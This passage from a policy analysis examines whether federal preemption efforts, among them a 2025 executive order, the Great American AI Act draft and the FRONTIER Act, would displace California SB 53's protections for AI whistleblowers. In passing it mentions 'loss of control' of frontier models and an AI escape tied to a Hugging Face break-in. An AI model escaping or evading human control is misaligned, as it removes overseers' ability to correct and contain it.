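| EU directive | Workers, contractors, former workers, suppliers' staff and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Set by member states; must include interim relief and full compensation | Contracts cannot waive rights; no forced arbitration |

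### When federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by naming the kinds of law it wants to displace. A court can also find preemption implied if a company could not obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

Under its closing provisions, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This changes little, since federal law would prevail anyway. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's federal contract. This could matter more to employees at companies that work for the military, for example if a contract barred them from discussing a secret project with state officials. But a contract that simply did not mention whistleblowing would not conflict with SB 53.

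Existing federal whistleblower laws do not appear to displace SB 53's whistleblower chapter, since a company can obey all of them by not retaliating.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It required the US attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California was the most affected state because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other.

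The order did not repeal SB 53 or excuse companies from obeying it. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order alone cannot do so. The government has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a law that overrides it.

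The federal government has sought to override state AI laws through both legislation and agency action. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

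The Justice Department and xAI also sued over Colorado's act. In May, Colorado replaced the act with a version that EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may therefore have helped weaken a state law before any court ruled on whether it was valid.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter would be difficult to challenge in a similar lawsuit because it regulates how companies treat employees, a traditional subject of state law, and requires no changes to any model. The transparency chapter is more vulnerable because it makes companies publish information about their models and safety practices.

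### What Congress has considered

In 2025, Congress considered a much broader ban, which would have stopped states for ten years, later cut to five, from enforcing many laws regulating AI. The Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove the ban from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

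The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* stated that the draft bill would not override state laws on frontier AI. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded that those laws would probably be affected most. The Forum's reading fits the draft's wording better, because SB 53's transparency chapter largely concerns how companies develop advanced models.

It is less clear whether the draft would suspend SB 53's whistleblower chapter. A company could argue that it would, because the chapter applies only to developers of very large models. An employee could answer that the chapter regulates retaliation rather than development. If the company won, employees would have to rely on the draft's own whistleblower section, which protects reports of violations of federal AI laws. They would lose SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers that break no law,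 and the right to an anonymous reporting channel.

Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although a court might question whether a duty that California has imposed since January 2026 is "new".

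Whistleblowing is not on this list, and the summary describes no federal whistleblower section that would replace the state protections, so the whistleblower chapter would probably survive. The chapter has its own definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, so a covered employee could still report a danger that breaks no law even if the transparency chapter no longer applied. A company might argue that the internal channel is a form of incident reporting, but the channel exists mainly to let employees warn their superiors.

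The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could even give employees more to report. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It also preserves generally applicable laws, such as section 1102.5, which protects reports of federal as well as state violations. If a company hid an escape like the Hugging Face break-in from the federal government, an employee in any department could report the violation and rely on section 1102.5 for protection.

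On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more. Broadband Breakfast expects the question to move to a House with a Democratic majority in January. The change would make SB 53 less likely to be displaced, though courts might struggle to compare laws that are stricter in some ways and looser in others. For example, California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

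### The bills after the September warnings

Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 gave federal legislation new momentum. On 10 September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill. Two days later, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) described a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block the deployment of models that create catastrophic risks.

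That description mentions neither whistleblowers nor preemption, so the bill's effect on SB 53 would depend on its final wording. Testing requirements alone would not displace the whistleblower chapter, because a company can both test its models and refrain from retaliation. But Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and he might want preemption in return for his support.

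Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That bill, too, would leave state employment protections in place unless it expressly overrode them or created a real conflict with them.

The momentum had not produced agreement, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut" by mid-September. In October, the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat released another framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

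| Proposal | Its own employee protections | Likely effect on SB 53's whistleblower chapter |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Broad | Survives; the bill has no clause overriding state law |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | For reports of violations of federal AI laws | Uncertain; might be suspended for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | None in its official summary | Probably survives, though the transparency chapter might not |
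| FRONTIER Act with a federal floor | None required by the floor itself | Should survive |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune bill | None in the published description | Depends on whether the final text preempts state law |

### One national rule or many state rules?

The best argument for a national rule is that AI companies and their staff are not all in California. LawAI notes that nobody can know where important future developers will be. A researcher's protection now depends on the state they work in, and many state laws protect only reports of legal violations. Employees could also learn about a well-publicized federal law more easily than about a patchwork of statutes and court decisions.

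The federal government is also better placed to act on some warnings. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security. Congress, unlike the states, can also exclude whistleblower claims from the Federal Arbitration Act or extend federal trade-secret immunity to reports of dangers that break no law.

Supporters of state rules answer that California has passed protections while Congress has only proposed them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said that the Great American AI Act "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". States can also correct mistakes in their own laws by copying one another. For example, California could adopt New York's coverage of contractors, and New York could adopt California's anonymous channel.

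Companies can reasonably object to sending different reports to several states by different deadlines, but they have much less reason to object to differing whistleblower protections. A company that never punishes anyone for a reasonable safety warning will comply with nearly all of these laws, whatever their definitions. The most useful federal law would therefore set a national minimum, void forced arbitration of whistleblower claims, and let states protect more people. Grassley's bill comes close, though it would also need to cover breaches of state AI laws and first warnings about a danger.
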